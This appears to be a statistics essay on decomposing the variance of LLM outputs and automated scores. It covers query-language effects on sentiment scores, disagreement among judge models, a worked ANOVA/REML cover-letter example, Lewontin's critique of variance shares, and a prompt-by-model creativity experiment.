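In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) studied a case where this problem could change the main finding. The data are 12,933 answers to questions about brands and industries, from a design that crossed 20 brands, eight languages, three AI providers and 15 prompts. Żatuchin scored each answer with a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as negative, neutral or positive. An answer scored 0 if "neutral" was the most probable label. Otherwise, its score was the classifier's confidence in the most probable label, with a minus sign if that label was "negative".

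This rule creates sudden jumps in the score. If the classifier gives an answer a 45% chance of being neutral and a 44% chance of being negative, the score is 0. If those two figures swap, the score is −0.45. About 92% of answers scored exactly 0, so the variance came from the remaining 8%.

The query language accounted for 26.49% of the fitted variance and the brand for only 1.46%. One might conclude that the choice of language strongly affects how favourably AI models describe companies. But English made up an eighth of the answers and received 591 of the 668 negative scores. The classifier labelled 36.5% of English answers negative, compared with 0.7% in the other seven languages combined. Żatuchin then fitted the same model without English:

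| Source | Variance, all languages | Share | Variance without English | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query language | 0.01099 | 26.49% | 0.00073 | 5.07% |
| Brand | 0.00061 | 1.46% | 0.00032 | 2.23% |
| Provider | 0.00068 | 1.64% | 0.00009 | 0.60% |
| Prompt | 0.00044 | 1.06% | 0.00012 | 0.80% |
| Residual | 0.02878 | 69.35% | 0.01323 | 91.30% |
| Total | 0.04150 | 100% | 0.01449 | 100% |

Leaving out any one of the other languages hardly changed the language share, which stayed between 26.8% and 28.0%. Comparing shares alone is risky, as the brand row shows. When English was removed, the brand variance fell by almost half, but its share rose because the total variance fell by an even larger proportion. Subtracting 5.07 from 26.49 also does not give "the effect of English", since the two percentages have different denominators.

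The English answers may really have been more critical, or the classifier may detect criticism in English that it misses in languages such as Latvian or Czech. Of the eight languages, only English appears in the classifier's documented sentiment training data, which consists of tweets. The classifier also processed only the start of long answers and wasn't given the brand the question was about, so it could count a complaint about a competitor as negative. Żatuchin's data can't separate these explanations without people reading a sample of answers in each language, which nobody did for this study.

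The November 2026 revision claims much less than the first version. It keeps the 26.49% figure, which Żatuchin reproduced exactly, but presents it as a property of the classifier's scores instead of a finding about brand sentiment. It withdraws the first version's D study, which projected how to divide a query budget, because the projection extrapolated beyond the three repeated prompts and had no margins of error. Those prompts also covered different tasks: a description, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation. The revision no longer interprets the scores as recommendations or brand rankings.

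*The Language Blind Spot* (2026), a study of brand sentiment in twelve European languages, more readily treats such differences as real. It found the most positive scores in Estonian and Lithuanian and the most negative in English and German. It suggests that models draw on more critical journalism in English and German, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this. Żatuchin's classifier had training data in English and German but not in Estonian or Lithuanian. *The Language Blind Spot* used a classifier from the same XLM-R family, and that classifier might explain the ordering if its training data were similar.

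### Shares of rating error

Messing's total evaluation error includes variance from the items scored, prompt wording, judge model and temperature, and from interactions between these sources. Averaging over more items or wordings reduces some of this variance. Messing recommends reporting how much the result changes with the choice of judge or temperature.

For a test on a safety benchmark, Messing collected responses from four models to 36 risky requests. He dropped three refusals, which left 141 request-response pairs. Three judge models each labelled every pair safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five judge-prompt wordings and three temperatures, giving 50,760 verdicts.

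The interaction between items and judges was the largest component, at 43.9% of the total variance. The judges disagreed about which items were safe but agreed on the overall proportion. The interaction remained one of the two largest components whichever judge Messing left out, so no single judge caused it. Prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Messing calculated that relying on one judge would increase the variance of the result by 106%.

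The shares also depend on the statistical scale. About 94% of verdicts were "safe", and the interaction's share rose from 44% to 87% when Messing used a logistic model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better. The interaction was the largest component either way, but neither percentage would apply to a benchmark with a different proportion of safe answers.

All of these are shares of rating error. The four models wrote their responses before the rating began, and Messing varied only the judging. "Prompt wording" here means the wording of the judge's instructions. Nobody rephrased the requests, so the small share for wording doesn't show that the four models are insensitive to how users phrase them. Differences between the models are part of the variance between items, along with differences between the requests and chance in the single response to each one.

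### Seven models read the same transcripts

Boustanifar and Mansouri also held the text fixed but varied only the model that scored it. Seven models from different companies rated 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment, uncertainty and integrity. Every model received the same definitions and scales.

On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2% came from models responding differently to particular calls, mixed with any noise. Differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 13% for integrity and 4% for the ratio of specific terms that the models miscounted.

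Some of the disagreement was about what "political risk" means. In a call by the retailer Best Buy, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs, while Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify doubtful scores, because agreement between two models was lower when both were confident.

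For a study with a single judge, the 32.2% is a bigger problem than the 33.4%. A judge that adds a point to every letter leaves the variance unchanged, but one judge's peculiar reactions to particular texts can't be distinguished from real differences between the texts. On these averages, the calls account for 34.4 of the 66.6 points that remain after excluding the 33.4%, so only about half of the variation in one model's scores would be common to the others. The average rank correlation between models, 0.52, is consistent with this. Newer models disagreed less but did not fully agree.

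### Checking the scorer

The most direct check is to have several judges score the same outputs. With $s$ for scorers, the design from the cover letter study becomes

$$\big(r : [(w : i) \times m]\big) \times s$$

If three judges each scored all 360 letters, the study would have 1,080 ratings without generating any new letters. Making the scorer a facet gives it its own variance component. It also separates the instruction component from the interaction between instructions and scorers, which can't be separated with only one judge. If the true instruction component is 4, the interaction is 2, and all other components total 4, a study with one judge would report an instruction share of 60%, though only 40% would hold for other judges.

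A researcher with only one judge model can reword its prompt as a partial substitute for using several judges. Zhu notes that this works even for a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It also helps to have each judge rate some letters twice, because otherwise its inconsistency between ratings looks like a stable opinion about a particular letter.

Averaging several judges helps more with ranking outputs than with estimating their absolute scores. In the earnings-call study, the average of seven models ranked calls with a reliability of at least 0.80 on ten of the thirteen measures, but absolute scores were that reliable on only five. A panel of judges may therefore be a fairly safe basis for claiming that casual instructions produce less formal letters, but a claim that a model's default formality is 8 out of 10 could easily change with a different panel.

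Adding more judges won't remove a bias that they share. A preference for longer texts is a commonly suspected bias, and Haase and colleagues included a length check in their study of creative ideas. A correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better. In Zhu's data, the number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the correct score. A better test is whether the gap between the judge's score and a human score grows with length, which is how Kishore found the bias in the simulated ratings. Researchers can also write a short and a long version of the same letter in the same tone and see whether the judge scores them differently.

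Both Messing's results and Żatuchin's recommendations support having people rate a subsample. Messing compared 45 combinations of prompt, judge and temperature with the majority vote of nine human raters. Single combinations ranged in accuracy from 66% to 84% and averaged 76.3%, while averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80%. Accuracy was lowest on the answers where the combinations disagreed most. It makes sense to send those answers to human raters first, but the sample should include others too, since judges can agree on a wrong score.

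Żatuchin recommends drawing the sample from every language, task, provider and score category, and hiding the automated scores from the raters. For cover letters, the sample would include some from every instruction and every model. Several people should rate each letter, because a single human rater can be unreliable too. In Kishore's simulated data, one human rater had a reliability of 0.69 and the average of three had 0.87.

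Judge and human scores should be compared separately for each instruction and model, because overall agreement can hide bias. Kishore's combined model scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average and had almost the same mean, despite their built-in length bias. If the judge scores every letter half a point too high, the variance shares don't change, but if it does so only for letters that users asked to be long, part of the instruction share for formality comes from the judge.

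## Estimating the variance components and reading the shares

Suppose a judge has scored each of the 360 cover letters for formality from 0 to 100. The letters cover six instructions, three wordings of each, and four models, with five runs per cell. The next step is to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The scores are invented so that the arithmetic gives round numbers.

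### A model of one score

The analysis treats each score as a sum:

$$X_{iwmr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_{w:i} + \nu_m + \nu_{im} + \nu_{(w:i)m} + \nu_{r:(w:i)m}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, and $i$, $w$, $m$ and $r$ stand for instruction, wording, model and run. Each $\nu$ is an effect, the number of points something adds to a score or subtracts from it.

For example, a casual letter scores 43 when the overall average is 70. Casual letters average 52, so the instruction effect $\nu_i$ is −18. Letters written from the same wording of the instruction average 49 across the four models, so the wording effect $\nu_{w:i}$ is −3. The model that wrote the letter averages 76 across all instructions, so its effect $\nu_m$ is +6.

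Adding the instruction and model effects to 70 gives a predicted average of 58 for this model's casual letters, but their actual average is 53. The difference of −5 is the instruction-by-model interaction $\nu_{im}$, which means that "casual" lowers formality more on this model than on the others. With the wording effect included, the prediction for this cell is 50. Its five letters average 51, so the wording-by-model interaction $\nu_{(w:i)m}$ is +1. The letter itself scores 8 points below its cell's average, so its run effect is −8. The run effect also includes the influence of anything the study did not record, such as inconsistency in the judge.

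In a G study, how much each kind of effect varies matters more than these individual effects. If the effects are independent of each other, the variance of a score is the sum of six components, one for each $\nu$.

### From mean squares to components

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates the components from averages. The letters' averages, rounded to whole points, are 80 for "formal", 78 for "formal but short", 71 for "long", 70 for prompts that mention neither tone nor length, 69 for "short" and 52 for "casual". The variance of these six averages is 98.3.

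That figure is larger than the instruction component, because the averages would differ a little even if the instructions did nothing. Each average rests on only three wordings, four models and 60 letters, so its expected variance is

$$\sigma_i^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_{im}^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma_{wm}^2}{12} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{60}$$

ANOVA multiplies the variance of the averages by the number of letters behind each one, which gets rid of the fractions. The result, 60 × 98.3 or about 5,900, is called a mean square. The other sources have mean squares too:

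| Source | Independent comparisons | Mean square | Expected value of the mean square | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 5 | 5,900 | $\sigma_r^2 + 5\sigma_{wm}^2 + 15\sigma_{im}^2 + 20\sigma_w^2 + 60\sigma_i^2$ | 90 | 45% |
| Wording | 12 | 260 | $\sigma_r^2 + 5\sigma_{wm}^2 + 20\sigma_w^2$ | 10 | 5% |
| Model | 3 | 3,900 | $\sigma_r^2 + 5\sigma_{wm}^2 + 15\sigma_{im}^2 + 90\sigma_m^2$ | 40 | 20% |
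| Instruction × model | 15 | 300 | $\sigma_r^2 + 5\sigma_{wm}^2 + 15\sigma_{im}^2$ | 16 | 8% |
| Wording × model | 36 | 60 | $\sigma_r^2 + 5\sigma_{wm}^2$ | 4 | 2% |
| Run | 288 | 40 | $\sigma_r^2$ | 40 | 20% |
| Total | 359 | | | 200 | 100% |

Stanford AIMS Lab calls this approach the method of moments: set each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solve the equations. It is easiest to start from the bottom of the table:

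$$
\begin{aligned}
\sigma_r^2 &= 40 \\
\sigma_{wm}^2 &= (60-40)/5 = 4 \\
\sigma_{im}^2 &= (300-60)/15 = 16 \\
\sigma_w^2 &= (260-60)/20 = 10 \\
\sigma_m^2 &= (3900-300)/90 = 40 \\
\sigma_i^2 &= (5900-260-300+60)/60 = 90
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line adds 60 back because the mean squares for wording and instruction-by-model both contain the wording-by-model and run terms, so subtracting both mean squares removes those terms twice.

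When a study leaves out one of the terms, that term's variance gets counted under another. With a single letter per instruction, all from one model, the six scores would have an expected variance of 160 instead of 90, and all of it would look like an effect of the instructions. Haase and colleagues call this the sampling fallacy and argue that it leads prompting studies to overestimate the effects of prompts. *The Dice Roll Method* reports components from a simple statistical model with one random effect for each combination of language model and prompt. In the letter study, this approach would assign 160 of the 200 points to "cells", with no way to tell how much came from the instructions and how much from the language models.

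This study treated the four models as fixed, so the instruction component describes how much the instructions differ when averaged over these four models in particular. *Mixed and Nested Models*, a statistics chapter for psychologists, gives the rule that a random factor crossed with a fixed one is compared with the error, not with the interaction. The researcher therefore subtracts only the wording mean square, which gives (5,900 − 260)/60, or 94. The extra 4 points are the interaction component divided by the number of models.

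### When to use REML

The ANOVA formulas assume that every cell has the same number of letters. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*, a tutorial, notes that few free programs handle unequal numbers. Of the two it names, only urGENOVA accepts missing data, and only G-String_V calculates generalizability coefficients.

A common alternative is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). It searches for the component values that make the observed scores most probable, with a correction for having estimated the averages from the same data. In the statistics language R, the lme4 package fits the letter study with one command:

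```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|instr) + (1|instr:wording) + (1|model)
     + (1|instr:model) + (1|instr:wording:model), REML = TRUE)
```

Each term in brackets corresponds to one component, and the program reports the run component as the residual. Kishore found that REML and ANOVA agreed to three decimals on balanced data. Deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no REML estimate by more than 0.001. ANOVA is still worth doing by hand once, because it shows which averages each component depends on. REML is the better default for a real study with failed requests and unequal cells.

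### Two instruction shares from the same table

Dividing 90 by 200 gives an instruction share of 45%. This is the share of the variation in formality that reflects what applicants requested when their letters come from a mixture of models, as they might in an employer's pool of applications.

The 40 points of variance between models don't affect an applicant who always uses the same model. For that applicant, the instruction-by-model interaction counts as instruction variance, and the wording-by-model interaction counts as wording variance. Within one model, the average components are therefore 106 for instructions (90 + 16), 14 for wordings (10 + 4) and 40 for runs, which makes the instruction share 106/160, or 66%.

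Both figures come from the same 360 letters, so a paper that reports "the instruction share" needs to name the denominator. The 66% is also an average over four models. With 90 letters from each, the researcher can calculate a separate share for each model, which would be more useful to a user choosing between them.

### Telling instructions apart

Suppose the goal of the D study is to rank the instructions by how formal their letters are, in a way that would hold for other wordings and other models. With $n_w$ wordings per instruction, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs per cell, the generalizability coefficient is

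$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma_{im}^2}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma_{wm}^2}{n_w n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_w n_m n_r}}$$

The model component is missing because every instruction goes to the same models. A model that writes stiffly raises the scores for all six instructions and leaves their order unchanged.

| Wordings | Models | Runs per cell | Outputs per instruction | Coefficient |
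|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 | 0.92 |

Three letters from three wordings are more informative than five letters from one wording, because repeating a prompt averages out only the run variance, while changing the wording also averages out the wording variance. With a single model, even an unlimited number of wordings and runs would give at most 90/106, or 0.85, because the interaction with that model never averages out.

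The guide to aiEvalR distinguishes this relative coefficient, which suits rankings, from an absolute one called Phi, which suits comparisons with a fixed standard. If a company requires letters to score at least 75, a model's tendency to write stiffly matters, so the error for Phi includes the model component. For a single letter, Phi is 90/200, or 0.45. This is the same as the instruction share across models, so that share also measures how dependable one letter is as evidence about its instruction.

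### Why repeat-run agreement is not enough

A researcher who tests only one wording on one model might take high agreement between repeated runs as a sign that the result is dependable. Kishore's simulated ratings of learners' requests show how misleading that agreement can be. The ratings cover 120 requests, which are the object of measurement, with three models, four versions of the marking prompt and five runs of each combination.

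Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was between 0.91 and 0.94 for every combination of prompt and model, but the coefficient for a single score was 0.74.

The variance components explain the difference. The component for the requests was 1.089. The interaction between requests and prompts was 0.052, the interaction between requests and models was 0.154, the three-way interaction was 0.072 and the run component was 0.108. If nothing changes between runs except chance, all three interactions count as signal, because the same prompt and model produce them every time:

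$$\frac{1.089+0.052+0.154+0.072}{1.475} = 0.93 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.089}{1.475} = 0.74$$

Variation between runs contributed 0.108 of the 0.386 in error that affects how the requests rank, so the usual check of repeating runs on one model misses almost three quarters of that error. More runs on one model could not have revealed that the models disagreed about which requests were more appropriate.

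The cover letters show the same pattern. Agreement between repeated runs of one wording on one model would be (90 + 10 + 16 + 4)/160, or 0.75, while the coefficient for instructions in general is 0.56.

### What changes the share

The instruction share depends on how much the instructions differ from each other. Suppose the researcher softens every request, so that "casual" becomes "slightly casual", and each instruction asks for half as much change. If the models respond in proportion, every instruction effect is halved. Variance is measured in squared points, so the instruction component falls to a quarter of its size, from 90 to 22.5, and the instruction-by-model interaction falls from 16 to 4. The total is now 120.5, and the instruction share drops from 45% to 19%, although the models follow instructions as well as they did before.

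Dropping one instruction can change the shares even more. "Casual" is 18 points below the overall average, and no other instruction is more than 10 points from that average. Without "casual", the variance of the remaining five averages is 25.3. Subtracting the 8.3 contributed by wordings, models and runs leaves an instruction component of 17. If the other components stay the same, the instruction share falls to 13%.

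The share can also rise when users have gained no influence. If engineers eliminate sampling variation without changing any cell's average, the total falls to 160 and the instruction share rises to 56%, but asking for a casual letter still lowers formality by the same 18 points. The letter becomes more predictable, which has some value, but the user has no more influence over its tone. (The 56% matches the first coefficient in the D study only because the model and run components happen to be equal.)

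If the researcher had picked four models that write alike, and the model component had been 10, the instruction share would have been 90/170, or 53%.

For yes-or-no attributes, an instruction can have a large effect but account for only a small share of the variance. Suppose half the requests ask for a letter that mentions salary, and the instruction raises the chance of a mention from 40% to 60%. The variance between the two groups is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.25, so the instruction share is only 4%, though a user who wanted salary mentioned would probably consider a 20-point increase large.

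### Lewontin's objection

Researchers in genetics long disputed these problems. Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, and some researchers took high estimates for IQ as evidence that better schooling could do little. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argued that this inference is mistaken and that the method itself is at fault.

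He starts by arguing that one can't divide an individual result between causes that interact. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. A cover letter likewise needs both a request and a model, so it is meaningless to say that 45% of this letter's formality came from the user.

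ANOVA avoids the problem by analyzing differences between cases instead of any one case. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which causes happened to vary in the population and how often each value occurred. A small genetic component could mean that genes have little effect on the trait, or that everyone in the population has the same genes. Similarly, a small instruction component could mean that the models ignore instructions, or that the researcher chose six instructions that ask for nearly the same thing.

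Lewontin also points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total. Suppose one model averages a score of 40 when asked for a casual letter and 80 when asked for a formal one, while another averages 58 and 62. The variance of these four averages is 202. If everyone switches to the first model, the differences between models disappear, but the variance rises to 400.

He proposed studying the norm of reaction instead, a table or graph of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. He allowed one exception, for cases where the effects are additive, meaning that a change of environment has the same effect on every genotype. The estimated differences then hold for any mix of genotypes and environments.

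### What random assignment adds

Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, accept that heritability is local but argue that it can still have a causal meaning. In their example, plants of two genotypes grow at three temperatures. One genotype reaches heights of 5, 10 and 15 units, and the other 15, 20 and 25. Genotype accounts for 60% of the variance. If every plant had the same genotype, the variance would fall by 60%, whichever genotype that was.

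They then change the heights of the second genotype to 27, 20 and 13, so that its plants are shorter at higher temperatures. Genotype now accounts for 50.3% of the variance. But giving every plant the first genotype would cut the variance by 66%, and giving every plant the second would cut it by 34%. The 50.3% share is the average of these two reductions and doesn't describe either one.

Lu and Bourrat's argument also requires that genotype and environment be independent, which is often false for people. Real chat logs can have a similar problem: people who want casual letters may prefer certain models, which makes the effects of the request and the model hard to separate. In a crossed study, the researcher ensures independence by sending every instruction to every model. The difference of −18 points between the average scores for "casual" and the baseline can therefore be read as the average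 effect of asking for a casual letter, for these models, wordings and settings.

Lewontin noted that norms of reaction for complex human traits are impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. But the same instruction can be sent to four models repeatedly. An instruction's average scores on the four models form its norm of reaction, and a variance study already has the data to calculate them. Publishing those 24 averages next to the variance components would address much of Lewontin's complaint.

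Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees with Lewontin that the estimates describe a particular population but disagrees that they are useless. Freese's view seems right for generated outputs too. An instruction share is a fair summary of how much requests matter among a given set of users and models, as long as nobody treats it as a permanent property of the models.

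Even with random assignment, an average effect depends on what the researcher averaged over. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai show this in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, using a survey in which people chose between invented political candidates with randomly assigned characteristics. On average, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. But the survey gave every combination of characteristics equal weight, including combinations that are rare among real politicians. When they reweighted the profiles to resemble the actual US Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. An average effect over six equally weighted instructions or four equally weighted models could mislead in the same way if real users mostly choose one instruction or one model.

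The measured effect of an instruction also includes the effect of its wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing the gender changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure is poor evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. The letter study allows a similar check because it has three wordings of each instruction. The variance between wordings of the same instruction is 10 and the variance between instructions is 90, so phrasing alone is unlikely to explain the differences between instructions.

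Even a perfect experiment can't determine one version of the share exactly. In *Heritability*, Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) imagine the same individual in exactly the same environment but with different genes. For a letter, this means the same model and the same chance events with a different instruction. Their share is half the average squared difference between the two outcomes, divided by the total variance, so it includes every interaction between the instruction and anything else. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the data give only a range. For the letters, their formulas give a lower limit of 106/200, or 53%, and an upper limit of 160/200, or 80%. The range is wide because a chance event that makes a formal letter stiffer might make a casual letter looser, and no experiment can rule that out.

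### Points instead of percentages

The size of an effect is usually more useful for deciding what to do than its share of the variance. *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) gives the example of a farmer with three fertilizers and three breeds of plant. Fertilizer accounts for far more of the variation in height than breed does, with a sum of squares of 5,400 against 150. But suppose the farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilizers, which adds 3 units to the average height, or a complete switch to the best breed, which adds 5. The farmer should switch breeds, although the variance shares would suggest changing the fertilizer.

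Like the farmer, a user who wants a less formal letter benefits from knowing that adding "casual" lowers the score by about 18 points and that choosing a different wording typically changes it by about 3. The 45% share doesn't help with that choice. It also doesn't show whether 18 points is as much as the user wanted, because the share can be high even when every output misses its target.

### How uncertain the components are

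The instruction component is an estimate of a variance from six numbers. If the six instructions are a random sample from a wider range and their effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. The multipliers depend on the number of levels:

| Levels sampled | Lower limit, times the estimate | Upper limit, times the estimate |
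|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

Applying the multipliers for six levels to the instruction mean square of 5,900, and treating the other mean squares as exact, gives an interval of about 30 to 583 for the instruction component. If the other components stay at their estimates, the instruction share, estimated at 45%, could be anywhere from 21% to 84%.

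The run component is based on 288 comparisons, and its interval is narrow, from 34 to 47. Kishore's simulated study shows the same pattern. The run component was 0.108, with an interval from 0.104 to 0.112, while the prompt component, estimated from four prompts, was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Even with thousands of outputs, the variance between prompts can't be estimated precisely from only four prompts. Kishore recommends six to ten checked wordings, which are easy to add.

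The uncertainty is much smaller if the six instructions and four models are the only ones of interest. The average score for each instruction then has a standard error of about 2 points, mostly because there are only three wordings. The difference between "casual" and the baseline is −18 points, give or take about 6. The study therefore estimates the effects of these instructions on these models fairly precisely but leaves the share for instructions in general almost unknown, which is another reason to report effects in points.

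A coefficient that combines several components has no simple formula for its confidence interval. *The Dice Roll Method* uses the bootstrap, drawing cells at random with replacement 2,000 times and recalculating the result for each draw. The bootstrap is biased for variance components unless the researcher corrects it, and Brennan provides corrections for any design. With six instructions, for example, a draw usually repeats some and omits others, which makes the variance between instructions about a sixth too small on average.

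*Knowledge without Wisdom* takes a Bayesian approach. It starts from a prior distribution for the components, updates it with the data, and calculates the coefficients using many draws from the updated distribution, so the coefficients reflect the uncertainty in every component. When a facet has only three or four levels, the choice of prior can strongly influence the results, so it is a good idea to try more than one.

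### Negative estimates

ANOVA can give a negative estimate for a variance component, even though a true variance can't be negative. If the wording-by-model mean square had been 35 instead of 60, the estimated component would have been (35 − 40)/5, or −1. A small negative estimate like this usually means that the true component is close to zero and the mean square came out slightly low by chance. Researchers usually report the negative value and use zero in later calculations. REML software normally keeps every component at zero or above and adjusts the others to fit, so its results can differ from ANOVA's when an ANOVA estimate is negative. A large negative estimate is more worrying because the statistical model may be wrong or the data mislabelled.

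A component estimated at zero may still have a true variance above zero, and with only three models, the true variance of the model component could be fairly large. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, the standard likelihood-ratio test of whether a component is zero uses the wrong reference distribution, because zero is the smallest value a variance can take. For a single component, the ordinary p-value is twice as large as it should be, so a reported 0.08 should be 0.04.

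### Bounded scores

A bounded scale can create interactions that don't reflect how models respond. Suppose that asking for a more formal letter would add 15 points to any model's score if the scale had no maximum. On a scale that stops at 100, a model that starts at 70 rises to 85, while a model that starts at 95 can only rise to 100. The analysis will then show an instruction-by-model interaction, and a reader may conclude that the second model is less responsive. Scores near the maximum also vary less from run to run, so the second model may look unusually consistent.

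Plotting the scores will show whether they bunch at either end. Kishore recommends reporting the distribution and checking the results against a model for ordered categories. Such a model assumes an underlying scale without limits and estimates the cut points at which a letter moves from, say, a 3 to a 4. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, treating ratings as ordinary numbers is usually defensible if there are at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. A scale from 0 to 100 has enough categories, but a judge that gives almost every letter 70, 80 or 85 is effectively using only three.

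### Missing outputs

Some requests produce a refusal, a reply that stops halfway or a score that the software can't read. REML works well when the resulting gaps in the data are random, as in Kishore's test with 3% of the scores deleted, but it doesn't correct for gaps that depend on the score itself.

Suppose the most casual letters often begin with a joke, and the scoring software rejects them because it can't find a greeting. The remaining casual letters average 57 instead of 52. If nothing else changes, the instruction component falls from 90 to about 58 and the instruction share from 45% to 34%, even though the models did what users asked.

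Kishore recommends reporting how many outputs were unusable and what the researcher did with them. It is safer to report the failure rate for each instruction and model, because an overall rate of 5% in this example could mean a few letters from every cell or nearly a third of the casual ones. If the rates differ much, the researcher can score the failed outputs by hand, or repeat the analysis with the missing scores set to plausible high and low values to see how far the variance components change. Refusals need a separate decision, because a refusal is a response to the instruction even though it has no formality score.

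## What published variance studies have found

The published study closest in design to the cover letter example is the plastic bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues, who ran every prompt on every model more than once. Other researchers separate instructions from wordings, or count every rewording as noise, so similar percentages can measure different things.

### Uses for a plastic bottle

In December 2025, Haase and colleagues sent each of 10 prompts to 12 models 100 times and collected 12,000 lists of uses for a plastic bottle. The task comes from a standard test of creativity. Software rated every idea for originality from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings within each response and counted its ideas, a score they call fluency. The scoring service timed out on 130 responses, which left 11,870.

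| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt × model | 12.07% | 10.83% (the remainder) |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

One study concludes that prompts can steer how original a model's ideas are but have little effect on how many it lists, which the study describes as largely an intrinsic property of the model.

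The conclusion about originality still holds, but three prompts produce most of the effect. One told the model to forget what bottles are for and to be bold and weird (average score 3.88), one told it to avoid generic ideas (3.81), and one told it that it was the most creative person on the planet (3.89). The other seven averaged between 3.46 and 3.63. Recalculating the variance components from the published averages and standard deviations without those three prompts lowers the prompt share from 36% to about 9%. The 36% therefore mostly reflects the difference between asking for uses and asking specifically for unusual ones.

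Some of the "minor" variations also changed the request. The prompt labelled as a change of phrasing asked for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas that go beyond typical uses", which the basic request did not. It raised average originality from 3.49 to 3.63, with a rise in all 12 models. With 100 runs per cell, a rise in every model is very unlikely to be chance, although Haase and colleagues describe the minor variations as on a par with the basic request. The prompt full of spelling mistakes, a purer test of wording, averaged 3.48, almost the same as the basic request.

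The experiment also lacks a baseline for originality, because even the basic prompt included a request for "original and creative ideas". The data therefore don't show how original the lists would have been if the user had simply asked for uses.

The 95% interval for the prompt share is narrow, from 35.82% to 37.14%, because the researchers resampled only the runs and kept the same ten prompts and 12 models each time. Treating the prompts as a sample from a wider population would widen the interval to roughly 21% to 66%, even with the models fixed.

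### The persona prompt

The prompt about the most creative person on the planet worked very well on some models and hardly at all on others. It also shortened the lists:

| Model | Originality, basic request | Originality, persona | Ideas, basic request | Ideas, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 3.52 | 4.39 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 | 4.26 | 45 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.30 | 3.84 | 31 | 22 |
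| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.03 | 4.34 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT 5.2 | 3.50 | 3.78 | 177 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39 | 3.51 | 19 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.39 | 3.50 | 66 | 19 |

The variance between models was 0.112 under this prompt and 0.037 under the basic request. Haase and colleagues suggest that a persona brings out creative ability only in models capable of role-play, and they contrast the strong responders with "smaller models like Llama 3.3 70B". But size doesn't explain the pattern. Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, gained 0.54 points, while Qwen, with 235 billion, gained 0.11. Qwen could produce more original lists, since the prompt about being bold and weird raised its score to 3.82. These models seem to respond to different kinds of request, but the experiment doesn't show why.

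The interaction between model and prompt matters to anyone who picks a model from a ranking. Grok came first under the persona prompt but eleventh when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. Gemini came first or second under every prompt.

Grok also produced 66 of the responses in the top 1% for originality, although it ranked only third on average. Haase and colleagues treat these as peaks that occur in some runs, but the persona prompt is a more likely explanation than luck. A response needed a score of 4.36 to reach the top 1%, and Grok averaged 4.39 with that prompt, so an ordinary response would usually qualify.

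### A default that nobody tried to change

No prompt specified a number of ideas, so the 4.22% for fluency is not evidence that models resist instructions about length. Almost all the prompts contained a request for "all" the ideas, and wording that stays the same across prompts can't contribute to the variance between them. Haase and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that fluency measures default output volume, not the capacity to produce more on demand.

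The number of ideas was easy to change. The persona prompt never mentioned quantity, but it cut the average from 57.6 ideas to 20.5, and the count fell in all 12 models. The prompt about avoiding generic ideas cut the average to 24.3. These two prompts account for about 72% of the variation between the ten prompt averages. Prompts still account for a small share of the total variation because the differences between models are so much larger, but a GPT 5.1 user would see the list shrink from 216 ideas to 55, which is a large effect in practice.

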